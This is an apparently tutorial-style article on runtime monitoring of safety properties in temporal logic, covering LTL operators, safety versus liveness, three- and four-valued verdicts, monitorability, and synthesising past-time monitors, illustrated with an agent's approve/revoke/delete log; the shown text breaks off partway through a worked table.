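# Runtime monitoring of safety properties written in temporal logic

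## What a runtime monitor does

Runtime monitoring means checking a computer system against a stated rule while the system runs, or afterwards from a record of what it did. Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for rules about the order of events, such as that one event must come before another or must never follow it. A program called a monitor reads the events one at a time and reports when they break the rule. Computer scientists call the field runtime verification. It began with ordinary software, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft, cars, robots and agents in which a language model chooses the actions.

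Take a software agent that looks after a set of records. It may delete a record only if someone has approved deletion and nobody has revoked the approval since. (An approval here covers deletion in general, not one particular record.) Suppose the system leaves this log:

1. approve
2. read
3. delete
4. revoke
5. delete
6. approve
7. delete

Only the fifth event breaks the rule. To stop it and allow the others, a check has to track whether an approval or a revocation came last. The third, fifth and seventh events are the same call, so a check that looks at each call alone has to pass or stop all three, and it gets at least one wrong. Looking one event further back does not help much, because the third event comes right after a read, and a read can follow a revocation as easily as an approval. Recording only that an approval exists is not enough either, because one existed at the fifth event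 too.

An *event* is one recorded occurrence, such as a sensor reading or a tool call (an agent's request to run some outside function). A *trace* is the finite sequence of events observed so far. An *atomic proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false at each step of a trace, such as "a deletion happens now", which the rule below shortens to "delete". Each step in the log has one event, so exactly one of approve, read, delete and revoke is true at each step. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define a *monitor* as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". The *verdict* is the monitor's result at a given step, which is violated, satisfied, or inconclusive if the trace does not yet settle the matter. On the log above, the verdict is inconclusive for the first four events and violated from the fifth onwards. The new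 approval at step 6 makes the deletion at step 7 legitimate, but it does not undo the violation at step 5.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends the ordinary connectives, such as "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), with operators that refer to other steps of the trace. Some operators refer to steps after the current one, and others to steps before it. LTL with only the backward-referring operators is called past-time LTL.

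| Operator | Plain reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X p (next) | p is true at the next step | On "read, delete", X delete is true at step 1 |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | On "read, read, delete", F delete is true at step 1 |
| G p (always) | p is true now and at every later step | On "read, delete", G ¬delete is false at step 1 |
| p U q (until) | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that | On "read, approve, delete", ¬delete U approve is true at step 1 |
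| previously p | p was true one step ago | On "approve, read", previously approve is true at step 2 |
| once p | p is true now or was true at some earlier step | On "approve, read, delete", once approve is true at step 3 |
| always in the past p | p is true now and was true at every earlier step | On "revoke, approve", always in the past ¬revoke is false at step 2 |
| p S q (since) | q is true now or was true earlier, and p has been true at every step after that | On "approve, revoke, delete", ¬revoke S approve is false at step 3 |

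Some of these operators can be defined using others. "Once p" is the same as "true S p", and "always in the past p" is the same as "not once not p". Havelund and Roşu keep the extra operators in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* because they make rules shorter and more natural to write.

With these operators the running rule is:

**G(delete → (¬revoke S approve))**

The formula means that at every step, if a deletion happens, then an approval has happened and no revocation has happened since. The part in the inner brackets is true at steps 1 to 3 of the log, false at steps 4 and 5, and true again at steps 6 and 7. Deletions happen at steps 3, 5 and 7, so the whole condition fails only at step 5. Although the outer G covers future steps, everything inside it refers only to the current and earlier steps, so a monitor can check each deletion using the events recorded so far.

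The choice of operator changes what the rule permits. The S above is what Havelund and Roşu call *strong* since, which requires that an approval occurred. Their *weak* since is also true when no approval occurred, provided that no revocation did either. A log consisting of a single deletion would therefore satisfy the weak version of the rule, which is plainly not what the rule's author wanted.

The start of the trace also needs a convention, because the first step has no predecessor. Havelund and Roşu assume that the system was unchanging before monitoring began, so at step 1 "previously p" has the value of p. They considered making it false instead, but found that inconvenient for related propositions such as "gate up" and "gate down", because the gate would previously have been neither. No convention of this kind prevents a wrong verdict on the example rule if the monitor starts late.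 If the first event is missing from the log, the deletion at step 3 looks like a violation, because the approval that permitted it is not in the trace.

An approval can be treated as an event, which happens at an instant, or as a condition, which holds over time. The Monitoring and Checking project (MaC), an early runtime-monitoring effort centred on the University of Pennsylvania, gave events and conditions different types in its specification language. *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* (Kannan, Kim and colleagues, 2019) explains that the monitor should treat missing observations of each differently: if it does not observe an event at some instant, it should conclude that the event is not occurring, but if it has no fresh observation of a condition, it should conclude that the condition has not changed. MaC's one core temporal operator builds a condition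 out of two events: [approve, revoke) is true when an approval has occurred and no revocation has followed it. The running rule could therefore also be written "delete → [approve, revoke)". The two versions agree on a log with one event per step. They can differ if a system records an approval and a revocation in the same step: under Havelund and Roşu's definitions, the since formula is true at that step and the interval formula is false, so someone has to decide which reading the organisation meant.

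### Safety properties, liveness properties and bad prefixes

The running rule is a *safety property*, a kind of requirement particularly well suited to monitoring. Every violation of a safety property shows in some finite trace, and nothing that follows can undo it. Informally, a safety property means that some "bad thing" never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives mutual exclusion and first-come-first-served as examples. In mutual exclusion, the bad thing is two processes being in a protected section of code at the same time. In first-come-first-served, it is serving a request ahead of an earlier one that is still waiting.

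Their formal definition treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, with a program that halts repeating its last state forever. A property P is the set of sequences that comply with it. P is a safety property if every sequence σ outside P has a finite initial part with no continuation in P. Later authors call such an initial part a *bad prefix*. In the log, the first five events form a bad prefix of the running rule, since no later event can bring the trace back into compliance. The first four events do not, because the agent might never delete anything again. The definition therefore guarantees that every violation becomes certain at an identifiable point, when a monitor can report it.

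A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happen, with no limit on when. For example, G(request → F answer) requires that every request for approval eventually get an answer. A request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one for which every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies the property. A liveness property therefore has no bad prefixes, so a monitor can never report it violated.

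Many everyday requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, ¬delete U approve forbids deletion before an approval (safety) and requires an approval at some time (liveness). Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. So even when a requirement as a whole looks unsuited to monitoring, its safety part may have bad prefixes that a monitor can detect.

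### Checking events live or from a log

*Online monitoring* checks events as they occur, while *offline monitoring* checks a stored log afterwards. Both check the same rule and look for the same violations, but an online monitor shares the system's time and memory, so it needs to handle each event efficiently. The efficiency of generating the monitor from the formula matters much less, as Leucker and Schallhart note, because that typically happens once. An online monitor should also work forwards, updating its state with each new event, because a method that searches backwards through the trace would in the worst case have to store all of it.

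An offline monitor can read the log in any order and without time pressure. It will find the fifth event just as reliably as an online monitor, but only after the record has been deleted. An online monitor may also be too late if the program doesn't wait for its verdict. MaC's tool for Java programs sent its observations to a separate monitor and let the program continue without waiting, which, as Kannan and colleagues explain, kept the disturbance to the program's timing small. To prevent the deletion, a monitor must hold the call back until it reaches a verdict.

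### How monitoring differs from model checking and testing

Model checking is the established automatic method for showing that a system obeys a temporal-logic rule. It takes a model, which is a precise description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, and determines whether *all* the model's executions comply. A monitor determines whether a single trace complies, which is generally a much easier problem. Leucker and Schallhart compare the computational complexity of the two problems using nondeterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that accept or reject sequences. Deciding whether every sequence accepted by one automaton is also accepted by another is PSPACE-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether an automaton accepts one given sequence is NLOGSPACE-complete, so it can be done in polynomial time.

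In practice, model checking is difficult because of *state explosion*. Thirty independent yes-or-no variables have over a billion combinations of values, and a real program has far more variables. A monitor, by contrast, needs to store only the information about the past that its rule depends on. For the rule in the running example, that is a single bit recording whether an approval is in force.

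The larger practical advantage of monitoring is that it needs no model of the system. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart point out in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* that it therefore works on black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody has described. Monitoring also examines the real system, whereas model checking examines a model, and the implementation may behave slightly differently. Proofs about a model often rest on assumptions about the system's environment too, and a monitor can check whether those hold in the field. For these reasons, researchers in the area mostly present monitoring as a complement to proof.

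Monitoring gives no information about runs that nobody observed. Suppose the agent has a fault that makes it ignore revocations. On a day when nobody revokes anything, its trace might be "approve, delete, read, delete". This trace complies, so the monitor does not detect the fault. Given a faithful model of the agent, a model checker would construct a run in which a revocation comes before a deletion, and so find the fault before deployment.

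A runtime monitor cannot conclude from a long trace without violations that none will follow. One branch of model checking does something close to this for systems with finitely many states. Any endless run of such a system must eventually return to a state it has visited before, so examining all runs up to a certain length covers every possible loop. Bauer and colleagues explain that a monitor cannot use this method because the number of states is usually unknown and the monitor sees only a few variables of interest, so two moments that look identical in the trace may differ in some hidden respect. For example, an agent that has behaved correctly after fifty approvals may be in a different internal condition at the fifty-first.

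Testing is closer to monitoring, since it too examines only some runs. In the most familiar kind of testing, an engineer prepares inputs and expected outputs. In oracle-based testing, the engineer prepares only the inputs, and a separate program, the oracle, judges the behaviour. A monitor is in effect an oracle, except that software usually generates it from a formula, whereas testers usually write their oracles directly. Monitoring on its own supplies no inputs. A tester of the deletion agent would deliberately stage an approval, a revocation and then an instruction to delete, whereas a monitor in service can check that sequence only when it occurs.

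Leucker and Schallhart suggest that building a monitor into the finished product amounts to "testing forever" and is in a certain sense complete. This is fair if "complete" means that the monitor checks every run that takes place. This completeness is weaker than that of a proof, because the monitor may detect a fault only when it causes damage.

### From program proofs to monitoring tools

The logic is about two decades older than the tools. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, introduced F and G to prove programs correct, adapting them from tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with statements about the past and future. Earlier correctness proofs mostly concerned programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so a rule relating its input to its final output can't express what it means for it to be correct. Pnueli concentrated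 on two kinds of requirement, that something always hold (invariance) and that one situation always lead to another later (eventuality). Tense logic also had operators for the past, but he found the future ones "convenient and adequate" for his purpose and left the others out.

Runtime monitoring renewed interest in the past operators of temporal logic. The MaC project ran from 1997 to 2002, publishing its first papers in 1998 and 1999 and its Java tool in 2001. By the team's own account, the project began because proving safety and security properties in advance was difficult, while runtime monitoring looked feasible but had no formal framework. The team chose a past-time logic because every violation of a safety property shows in a finite prefix of the execution, so a monitor can detect it from what has already happened, without having to deal with uncertainty about the future.

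Temporal Rover, a commercial tool of the same period, let programmers write LTL properties as annotations in their source code and replaced each annotation with checking code that ran whenever execution reached it. Havelund and Roşu credit it as a major motivation for PathExplorer, which they helped to build at NASA's Ames Research Center, and name MaC as a further inspiration. PathExplorer received a stream of events from a running program and passed it to separate checkers. Some looked for deadlocks and other concurrency errors, and others looked for violations of temporal formulas, including past-time formulas that it compiled into small special-purpose programs. The events were sent as plain text, so the monitored software could be written in any mixture of languages, which mattered at NASA, where several systems combined C, C++ and Java. Havelund and Roşu acknowledged that their tool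 could not prove a system correct, but they hoped that software engineers would accept less coverage in return for a method that scales to real programs.

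## Writing a safety rule that a monitor can decide

In the English version of the running rule, "only if" makes approval a necessary condition of deletion, so "delete" goes to the left of the arrow. If the arrow were reversed, the formula would require the agent to delete at every step while an approval was in force, and would also allow it to delete at any other time. The writer also has to decide which recorded events make each proposition true and which part of the trace the restriction covers.

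### Recurring patterns

Many requirements take one of a few forms. Dwyer and colleagues surveyed specifications of concurrent and reactive systems and collected the recurring forms, which they called specification patterns. Absence, precedence and response are among the most useful patterns for an agent that must follow a policy.

Precedence needs one more operator, "p W q" (weak until), which means that p is true at every step before the first q, or forever if q never occurs. It differs from "p U q" only in that q need not occur.

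| Pattern | Requirement | Future form | Past form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | The agent never deletes | G ¬delete | G ¬delete |
| Precedence | No deletion comes before the first approval | ¬delete W approve | G(delete → once approve) |
| Response | Every request gets a response | G(request → F response) | none |

A pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace in which it applies. The running rule combines precedence over the whole trace with absence in a narrower scope, from each revocation to the next approval:

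**(¬delete W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬delete W approve))**

On the log from the previous section (approve, read, delete, revoke, delete, approve, delete), the approval at step 1 immediately satisfies the first half of the rule. The revocation at step 4 bans deletion again until the next approval, which comes at step 6, so the deletion at step 5 violates the rule.

This formula agrees on every trace with the past form, G(delete → (¬revoke S approve)). If a deletion at step k breaks the past form, either no approval occurred up to step k or a revocation followed the latest approval. In the first case, the deletion also breaks the first half of the future form. In the second, no approval lies between that revocation and step k, so the deletion breaks the second half. Conversely, a deletion that breaks the future form either has no approval before it or follows a revocation with no approval in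 between. Either way, the since condition is false. The argument does not assume one event per step, so the two formulas still agree if a system records an approval and a revocation in the same step. MaC's interval notation gives a different result in that case.

### Why a safety rule can always look backwards

The past form consists of "always" followed by a condition on what has happened so far. Roşu proves in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* that the safety properties are exactly the properties of this form. In one of his examples, which has the same structure as the running rule, a system should take a command from a user only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since.

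In the theorem, P is any set of finite traces, and "always P" is the set of traces for which every finite initial part belongs to P. For the running rule, P is the set of finite traces that do not end in an unauthorised deletion.

To show that "always P" is a safety property, suppose an infinite trace violates it. Then some initial part w of the trace is not in P. Every continuation of w also begins with w, so every continuation violates "always P", and w is a bad prefix. Conversely, let Q be any safety property, and let P be the set of finite traces that have at least one continuation satisfying Q. If a trace satisfies Q, all its initial parts are in P. If a trace violates Q, it has a bad prefix by the definition of safety, and that prefix is not in P. So Q is the same property as "always P".

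An author can therefore check whether a rule is a safety rule by trying to state, for each step, what must already have happened for that step to be acceptable. This is impossible for "every request gets a response", because whether an unanswered request is acceptable depends on what comes later.

The theorem does not guarantee that P is easy to check, or even that a formula for it exists. Roşu shows that there are as many safety properties as real numbers, while any language has only as many formulas as whole numbers, so every language leaves out most safety properties. Some safety properties are impossible for any program to monitor. For example, a rule might allow a deletion at step n only if the nth program, in some fixed numbering, eventually halts. This is a safety property, but a monitor for it would have to solve the halting problem. Rules written in LTL never cause this problem.

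### Three verdicts from good and bad prefixes

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, and a monitor has only a finite one. Bauer and colleagues bridge the gap with LTL3, a three-valued version of the logic that keeps LTL's formulas and their meaning on infinite traces. Given a formula and a finite trace, the verdict is

- *violated* if no infinite continuation satisfies the formula, which makes the trace a bad prefix;
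- *satisfied* if every infinite continuation satisfies it, which makes the trace a *good prefix*;
- *inconclusive* in every other case.

One example comes from C++, where a program initialises its static objects before its main function starts, in an order that the language leaves undefined. A thread that starts too early may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The rule ¬spawn U init forbids starting a thread before initialisation. If "spawn" comes first, the rule is violated. If "init" comes first, the rule is satisfied and the monitor can stop. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. With a two-valued logic, the monitor would have to report success or failure during those early steps, and either verdict would be misleading.

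The monitor can never give the running rule the verdict "satisfied", because a revocation followed by a deletion always remains possible. Even after a long run without a violation, the verdict is still inconclusive.

LTL3 also gives each verdict as early as the trace allows, which can be before any forbidden action occurs. Suppose an agent must delete a temporary file at some point and must delete nothing after a revocation, written F delete ∧ G(revoke → G ¬delete). After the trace "read, revoke", the agent has deleted nothing, but it can no longer meet both requirements, so the verdict is already "violated".

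LTL3's verdicts depend only on which infinite traces satisfy the formula, so equivalent formulas get the same verdicts, however awkwardly they are written. This is not true of some other monitoring methods, which look for what Kupferman and Vardi call an *informative prefix*, a finite trace that contains a complete step-by-step refutation of the formula as written. For example, G(¬delete ∨ X false) and G(¬delete ∨ F false), where "false" is a proposition that never holds, both mean the same as G ¬delete. Bauer and colleagues' analysis implies that a method of this kind would report a deletion one event late for the first formula and never for the second. LTL3 gives its verdict earlier, but a user may find it harder to see why no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula.

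### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Under LTL3, a monitor can never reach a verdict of true or false for some meaningful formulas. For example, the LTL formula GF report requires an agent to keep sending reports forever, so that at every step a report comes now or later. After any finite trace, the agent might report regularly from then on, which would satisfy the formula, or never report again, which would violate it. The verdict is therefore inconclusive at every step of every trace, and the smallest monitor for the formula has one state and ignores its input.

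G(request → F response) fails in the same way. It is a liveness property, so it has no bad prefix. It has no good prefix either, because a later request may go unanswered no matter how many earlier ones were answered.

Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an *ugly prefix* if none of its finite continuations is good or bad. A monitor can stop once it has read an ugly prefix, because its verdict will stay inconclusive. Following Pnueli and Zaks, they call a formula *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefix, which means that after any finite trace, some further sequence of events would produce a conclusive verdict.

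All safety properties are monitorable. So are their negations, the *co-safety properties*, for which every complying trace has a good prefix. F report is a co-safety property because the first report satisfies it permanently. It is also a liveness property, so a monitor can confirm some liveness properties.

Some monitorable properties belong to neither class. An example adapted from Bauer and colleagues is ((read ∨ wait) U close) ∨ G read, which says that the agent may read or wait until it closes its session, or it must read for ever. After any sequence of reads and waits, a close would permanently satisfy the formula and a deletion would permanently violate it, so a verdict always remains possible, which is all that monitorability requires. But an agent that reads for ever complies and one that waits for ever does not, and the monitor never reaches a verdict on either trace.

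Roşu uses "monitorable" more narrowly, defining a monitor as a machine that gets stuck when a violation occurs and does nothing else. Under that definition, the monitorable properties are exactly the safety properties. Calling a rule "monitorable" may therefore mean that the monitor will catch every violation, or only that it will never become useless.

Unmonitorable rules are common, at least in specifications that were not written for monitoring. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the collection behind Dwyer's patterns. For 43 of them, or 44%, the result was a one-state monitor that never decides. Mascle, Neider and colleagues repeated the experiment in *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* and got the same count. The formulas all come from one old collection of design specifications, and a team writing rules for a monitor could do much better by avoiding open-ended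 response rules.

### Adding a deadline

The usual repair for a response rule is a deadline. If a response must come within two steps of each request, the formula becomes

**G(request → (X response ∨ X X response))**

Any request followed by two steps without a response is now a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. By Roşu's theorem, it must also have a past form. One such form requires that, at every step, if a request occurred two steps ago, a response has come since.

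The new rule is stricter. A response at the third step satisfied the original requirement but violates this one, so someone has to choose the deadline. If the deadline is counted in steps and the agent hangs without producing events, the trace stops growing and the deadline never arrives. A deadline in seconds requires operators that refer to time and a monitor that keeps receiving the time even when the system produces no events.

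### The cost of finding out

A program can decide whether a formula is monitorable by building the formula's monitor and looking for a state from which no verdict can be reached. Mascle and colleagues note that this search is easy once the program has reduced the monitor to its smallest form, where any such state loops back to itself on every event.

Building the monitor is the hard part. Bauer and colleagues report that, in the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, and that no method that produces a single deterministic machine can avoid this. A check for monitorability can generate states as needed and keep only a few at a time, which reduces the memory required to exponential in the length of the formula.

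The worst case seems to be rare among rules that people write. When Mascle and colleagues ran Bauer's tool on the 97 formulas, no monitor had more than six states, and building one for each of the 54 monitorable formulas typically took about a tenth of a second. On this evidence, there is little reason to deploy a formula without checking it first. However, the formulas come from a collection chosen for its common patterns, and a long policy that joins dozens of conditions in one formula could need a larger monitor and take longer to build. Splitting such a policy into separate rules, each with its own monitor, is the obvious precaution.

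### When the log simply ends

An inconclusive verdict on a live system may become conclusive later, but an auditor with a finished log has no more events to wait for. Researchers have proposed several ways to get a more informative verdict from a trace that ends, and these methods give quite different results for the response rule without a deadline.

*Finite-trace LTL* treats the trace as the whole execution. "Eventually" means before the end of the log, so a request still unanswered at the end is a violation. "Next" is false at the last step because no step follows it, while a second operator, weak "next", is true there. This reading is right for a complete log, such as that of a finished batch job. On a live system, a monitor using it would report a violation at every request and withdraw it at every response.

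*Four-valued LTL*, which Bauer and colleagues proposed separately as RV-LTL, keeps LTL3's two firm verdicts and splits the inconclusive one in two. When LTL3 would be inconclusive, the verdict is "presumably true" if the formula holds on the log so far under the finite-trace reading, and "presumably false" otherwise. For the response rule, this shows whether a request is still open, which is useful on an operator's screen.

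Tian (2022), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, argues against the verdicts "presumably true" and "presumably false". A rule that is presumably true can still end up violated, and he sees no evidence that this seldom happens in practice. LTL formulas with the same meaning can also get different verdicts. "X response" and "¬X ¬response" are equivalent on infinite traces, but after a single request the first is presumably false and the second presumably true, merely because the trace has no second step yet. The objection is serious for software that rewrites formulas automatically, but matters less for a person who reads "presumably false" as "something is still outstanding".

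*Robust LTL*, introduced by Tabuada and Neider, grades how badly a trace breaks an "always" rule. Mascle and colleagues adapt it to monitoring, using the example of a drone that should fly stably throughout its mission. The monitor judges four properties separately as satisfied, violated or open: the drone is stable at every step, at every step from some point on, infinitely often, and at least once. After a shaky take-off, the first is violated and the others are open. Once the drone steadies, the last is satisfied. An ordinary LTL monitor would report a violation at take-off and nothing afterwards.

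Mascle and colleagues report that all 97 formulas are monitorable in robust LTL, against 55.7% under LTL3. This comparison overstates the advantage of robust LTL, because its definition of "monitorable" requires only that one of the four grades can always still be settled. For GF report, the only grade a finite trace can settle is whether the agent has sent at least one report, while the formula requires reports infinitely often. Similarly, the drone monitor's verdict never changes after one unstable step and one stable step, so a second loss of stability goes unreported. Some formulas, including the negation of GF report, are unmonitorable even in robust LTL. Robust LTL suits "always" rules where a brief early lapse is tolerable and recovery is worth recording. It offers little for a rule like the one on deletion, where each breach does its own damage.

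The remaining approach is to give the monitor a model of how the system may behave. Tian's monitors check only the continuations that the model allows. Suppose the agent never responds to anything after a crash. On the trace "request, crash", LTL3 gives an inconclusive verdict on the response rule, because a response is still logically possible. If the model includes the assumption about crashes, Tian's monitor reports a violation, because no allowed continuation contains a response.

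| Reading of G(request → F response) | "request, response" | "request, response, request" | the same, then "crash" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL3 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Finite-trace LTL | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Four-valued LTL | presumably true | presumably false | presumably false |
| Robust LTL | weakest grade satisfied, others open | no change | no change |
| LTL3, assuming no response after a crash | inconclusive | inconclusive | violated |

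Assumptions about the system can also let a monitor reach a verdict earlier. In Tian's main example, a belt carries bottles past one station that adds a red ingredient and another that adds a green one, and every bottle at the end of the line must contain both. A monitor with a model of the belt reports a violation as soon as a bottle leaves the first station without the red ingredient, while a monitor built from the rule alone has to wait until the bottle reaches the end. The model also lets the monitor check a rule about faults that no sensor records, by inferring them from the contents of the bottles.

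Tian proves that monitoring under assumptions is in general as hard as model checking, and undecidable for systems with infinitely many states. Adding an assumption can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. For example, F close ∨ GF report ("the session eventually closes, or the agent reports infinitely often") is monitorable because a "close" at any time satisfies it. If we assume that the session never closes, only GF report is left, and no finite trace can settle it.

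An assumption can also be wrong, so Tian adds a fourth verdict, *out-of-model*, for traces that contradict it. For example, if the agent does respond after a crash, the monitor replaces its earlier "violated" verdict with *out-of-model*. The monitor can't detect an error that never shows in the trace, so verdicts that depend on that error stand. This approach therefore suits systems whose physics or design is well understood, such as a production line, and is harder to justify for an agent whose behaviour nobody can model with confidence.

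Tian's monitors can also be reset to evaluate the rule from a new starting point while keeping their memory of earlier events. This is useful because the verdict stays "violated" once the example log breaks the rule at step 5. A monitor reset just before step 7 remembers the approval at step 6, so it accepts the legitimate deletion and can still catch the next bad one. Restarting the monitor at that point would erase the approval and make it reject the deletion.

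### Errors in the formula

A monitor can only be as good as its formula, and even the collection behind Dwyer's patterns contained basic errors. Bauer and colleagues found 108 entries labelled as LTL but could use only 97, because the rest were incomplete or written in CTL, a different temporal logic. A parser catches mistakes like these, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

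The running rule restricts only steps at which "delete" is true. If the system logs its deletions as "remove_record" and nobody has mapped that name to "delete", then "delete" is never true, every trace complies, and the monitor's output is the same as it would be for a well-behaved agent. A simple safeguard is to monitor F delete alongside the rule. Its verdict becomes satisfied at the first deletion the monitor recognises, so if it is still inconclusive after a month in which records have disappeared, something is wrong with the names or the recording.

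Putting a condition at the wrong level of a formula causes a worse version of this problem. Suppose a rule is meant to excuse the agent when the approval service is down, and is written as (G up) → G authorised, where "authorised" means that the current step contains no unauthorised deletion. The first outage, however brief, makes "G up" permanently false. This satisfies the whole formula, so the agent can then delete anything without violating it. Mascle and colleagues use an implication of this form to motivate robust LTL, which after a brief outage still requires unauthorised deletions to stop eventually. That requirement is too lenient for deletions because it allows any finite number of them. It is better to move the condition inside the G. The formula G(up → authorised) excuses the agent only at steps when the service is down.

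Implications also need care in robust LTL. Mascle and colleagues found a minor mistake in the original proof that its strictest grade coincides with ordinary LTL. The claim holds only after one rewrites every "p → q" as "¬p ∨ q". The two forms are equivalent in classical logic but not in robust LTL, so moving an existing rule from ordinary LTL to robust LTL can change its meaning.

**A wrong assumption about the first event can cause a false alarm.** At step 1, Havelund and Roşu give "previously p" the value of p, while Tian's tool, NuRV, follows the more usual definition and makes it false. The rule G(previously request → response) requires a response at the step after each request. If the trace begins with a request, Havelund and Roşu's convention makes "previously request" true at step 1, so the monitor reports a violation before the system has had a chance to respond. NuRV would correctly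 wait for step 2.

Under the other convention, "previously" is false at step 1, so two seemingly equivalent ways to forbid a deletion immediately after a revocation give different results there. The rule "delete → ¬previously revoke" allows a deletion at step 1, while "delete → previously ¬revoke" forbids it. The two rules agree under Havelund and Roşu's convention. Tian suggests how NuRV could support that convention but had not implemented it, so anyone who moves a rule from one tool to the other should test it on traces of one and two events.

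**A mistranslated sentence.** Each formula below is a plausible translation of the deletion rule, based on a slightly different reading of the English. The right-hand column lists which of the three deletions in the example log the formula rejects. Only the deletion at step 5 is unauthorised.

| Condition, at every step | What it requires | Deletions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| delete → (¬revoke S approve) | an approval, not revoked since | 5 |
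| delete → once approve | an approval at any earlier time | none |
| delete → previously approve | an approval immediately before | 3 and 5 |
| delete → ¬once revoke | no revocation at any earlier time | 5 and 7 |
| delete → ¬previously revoke | no revocation immediately before | 5 |

The formula "once approve" misses the real violation. The next two attempts catch it but also raise a false alarm on a deletion that had approval. Somebody has to investigate a false alarm, so it gets noticed, whereas a missed violation leaves no trace in the monitor's output. The last formula gives the right result on all three deletions but is still wrong, because it would accept the final event of "approve, revoke, read, delete" and a deletion that nobody had ever approved. The seven-event trace exposes three of the four errors. A short collection of such traces, each with the organisation's intended verdict,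 is probably the most useful document to keep beside a formula.

When a sentence has two translations, whether written by people or language models, software can find the traces that distinguish them. Bauer and colleagues note that each formula has a unique smallest deterministic monitor. If the smallest monitors for two formulas differ, they give different verdicts on some finite trace, and software can find it by searching the two monitors. A person can then decide which verdict the sentence calls for. If the monitors are identical and both formulas are safety properties, the formulas mean the same thing. This check won't catch an error if both translators misread the sentence in the same way. For formulas that aren't safety properties, identical monitors prove very little. For example, GF report and G(request → F response) are different requirements, but both produce the one-state monitor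 that never reaches a verdict.

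## Building a monitor from a past-time formula

An author can state any safety rule as "always" followed by a condition on the past. If the condition is a past-time LTL formula, an algorithm that Havelund and Roşu published in 2002 can turn it into a monitor automatically. The monitor looks back at most one step, so it does the same small amount of work for every event after the first, and its memory use never grows.

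### Computing each operator from the step before

The value of a past operator at the current step depends only on the current event and on values from the preceding step. The table gives each operator's recurrence, the formula that expresses this dependence. The operators include "start p", which is true at the step where p becomes true, and "end p", which is true at the step where p stops being true.

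| Operator | Value at the current step | Value at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| previously p | p was true at the preceding step | p |
| once p | p is true now, or "once p" was true at the preceding step | p |
| always in the past p | p is true now, and "always in the past p" was true at the preceding step | p |
| p S q (strong) | q is true now, or p is true now and "p S q" was true at the preceding step | q |
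| p S q (weak) | the same, with weak since on both sides | p or q |
| [p, q) (strong) | q is false now, and either p is true now or "[p, q)" was true at the preceding step | p and not q |
| start p | p is true now and was false at the preceding step | false |
| end p | p is false now and was true at the preceding step | false |

The recurrence for "since" follows from its definition. If ¬revoke S approve is true now, an approval occurred at some step j and no revocation has occurred after j. If j is the current step, approve is true now. If j is earlier, there is no revocation now, and the same approval made the formula true at the preceding step. Conversely, either case makes the formula true now, so the recurrence is exact. The monitor therefore only needs to store whether the formula was true one step ago, not when the approval happened.

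The paper's recurrence for weak since has strong since on its right-hand side, which must be a misprint. With that recurrence, ¬revoke S approve would become false at the second step of "read, read", although nobody has revoked anything.

"Until" also has a recurrence, but it refers to the next step, which has not happened yet. Future-time formulas therefore need a construction that takes more computation.

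### From recurrences to a program

The generator begins by numbering the subformulas, which are the formula itself and every formula inside it. It can leave out the outer G of the running rule, because the monitor checks the condition at every step anyway. The remaining formula has six subformulas:

- 0: delete → (¬revoke S approve)
- 1: delete
- 2: ¬revoke S approve
- 3: ¬revoke
- 4: revoke
- 5: approve

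Every formula has a lower number than its parts, so a program that goes through the formulas from 5 down to 0 evaluates each part before the formula that contains it.

Imagine a table with a row for each step of the trace and a column for each subformula. The program fills it in row by row, using earlier entries to compute later ones, a technique known as dynamic programming. Since each row depends only on the current event and the row above, the program needs just two rows at a time. Havelund and Roşu keep them in two arrays of bits, *now* for the current step and *pre* for the preceding one. For the running rule, the program is:

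```
pre[2] ← 0
for each event e:
    now[5] ← (e is approve)
    now[4] ← (e is revoke)
    now[3] ← not now[4]
    now[2] ← now[5] or (now[3] and pre[2])
    now[1] ← (e is delete)
    now[0] ← (not now[1]) or now[2]
    if now[0] = 0: report a violation
    pre ← now
```

The generator writes one assignment for each subformula. An atomic proposition becomes a test on the current event or state, a connective combines bits that the program has already computed, and a temporal operator becomes its recurrence.

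Havelund and Roşu's printed program differs from the version above only in that it uses the first event to fill *pre* and starts the loop at the second event. Because the test for a violation is inside the loop, the program never tests step 1. This doesn't affect the result in their example, whose rule cannot fail at that step. With the running rule, however, the program would miss an unauthorised deletion at the start of the log. The version above avoids this by starting the loop at the first event. Setting pre[2] to 0 beforehand gives "since" the correct value at step 1.

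To keep the presentation simple, their printed generator handles only the start, end and strong interval operators. They prove that these can express the others, and that any one of "previously", "start" and "end" is also enough when combined with either version of "since" or of the interval. However, translating a rule into a small set of operators can increase the memory its monitor needs. For example, expressing "p S q" with an interval gives q ∨ [previously q, ¬p), which has two temporal operators instead of one.

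### Running it on the seven-event log

The table shows the bits that the program computes at each step. The pre[2] column holds the value carried over from the preceding row.

| Step | Event | now[5] approve | now[4] revoke | now[3] ¬revoke | pre[2] | now[2] since | now[1] delete | now[0] rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | read | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
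| 3 | delete | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | revoke | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
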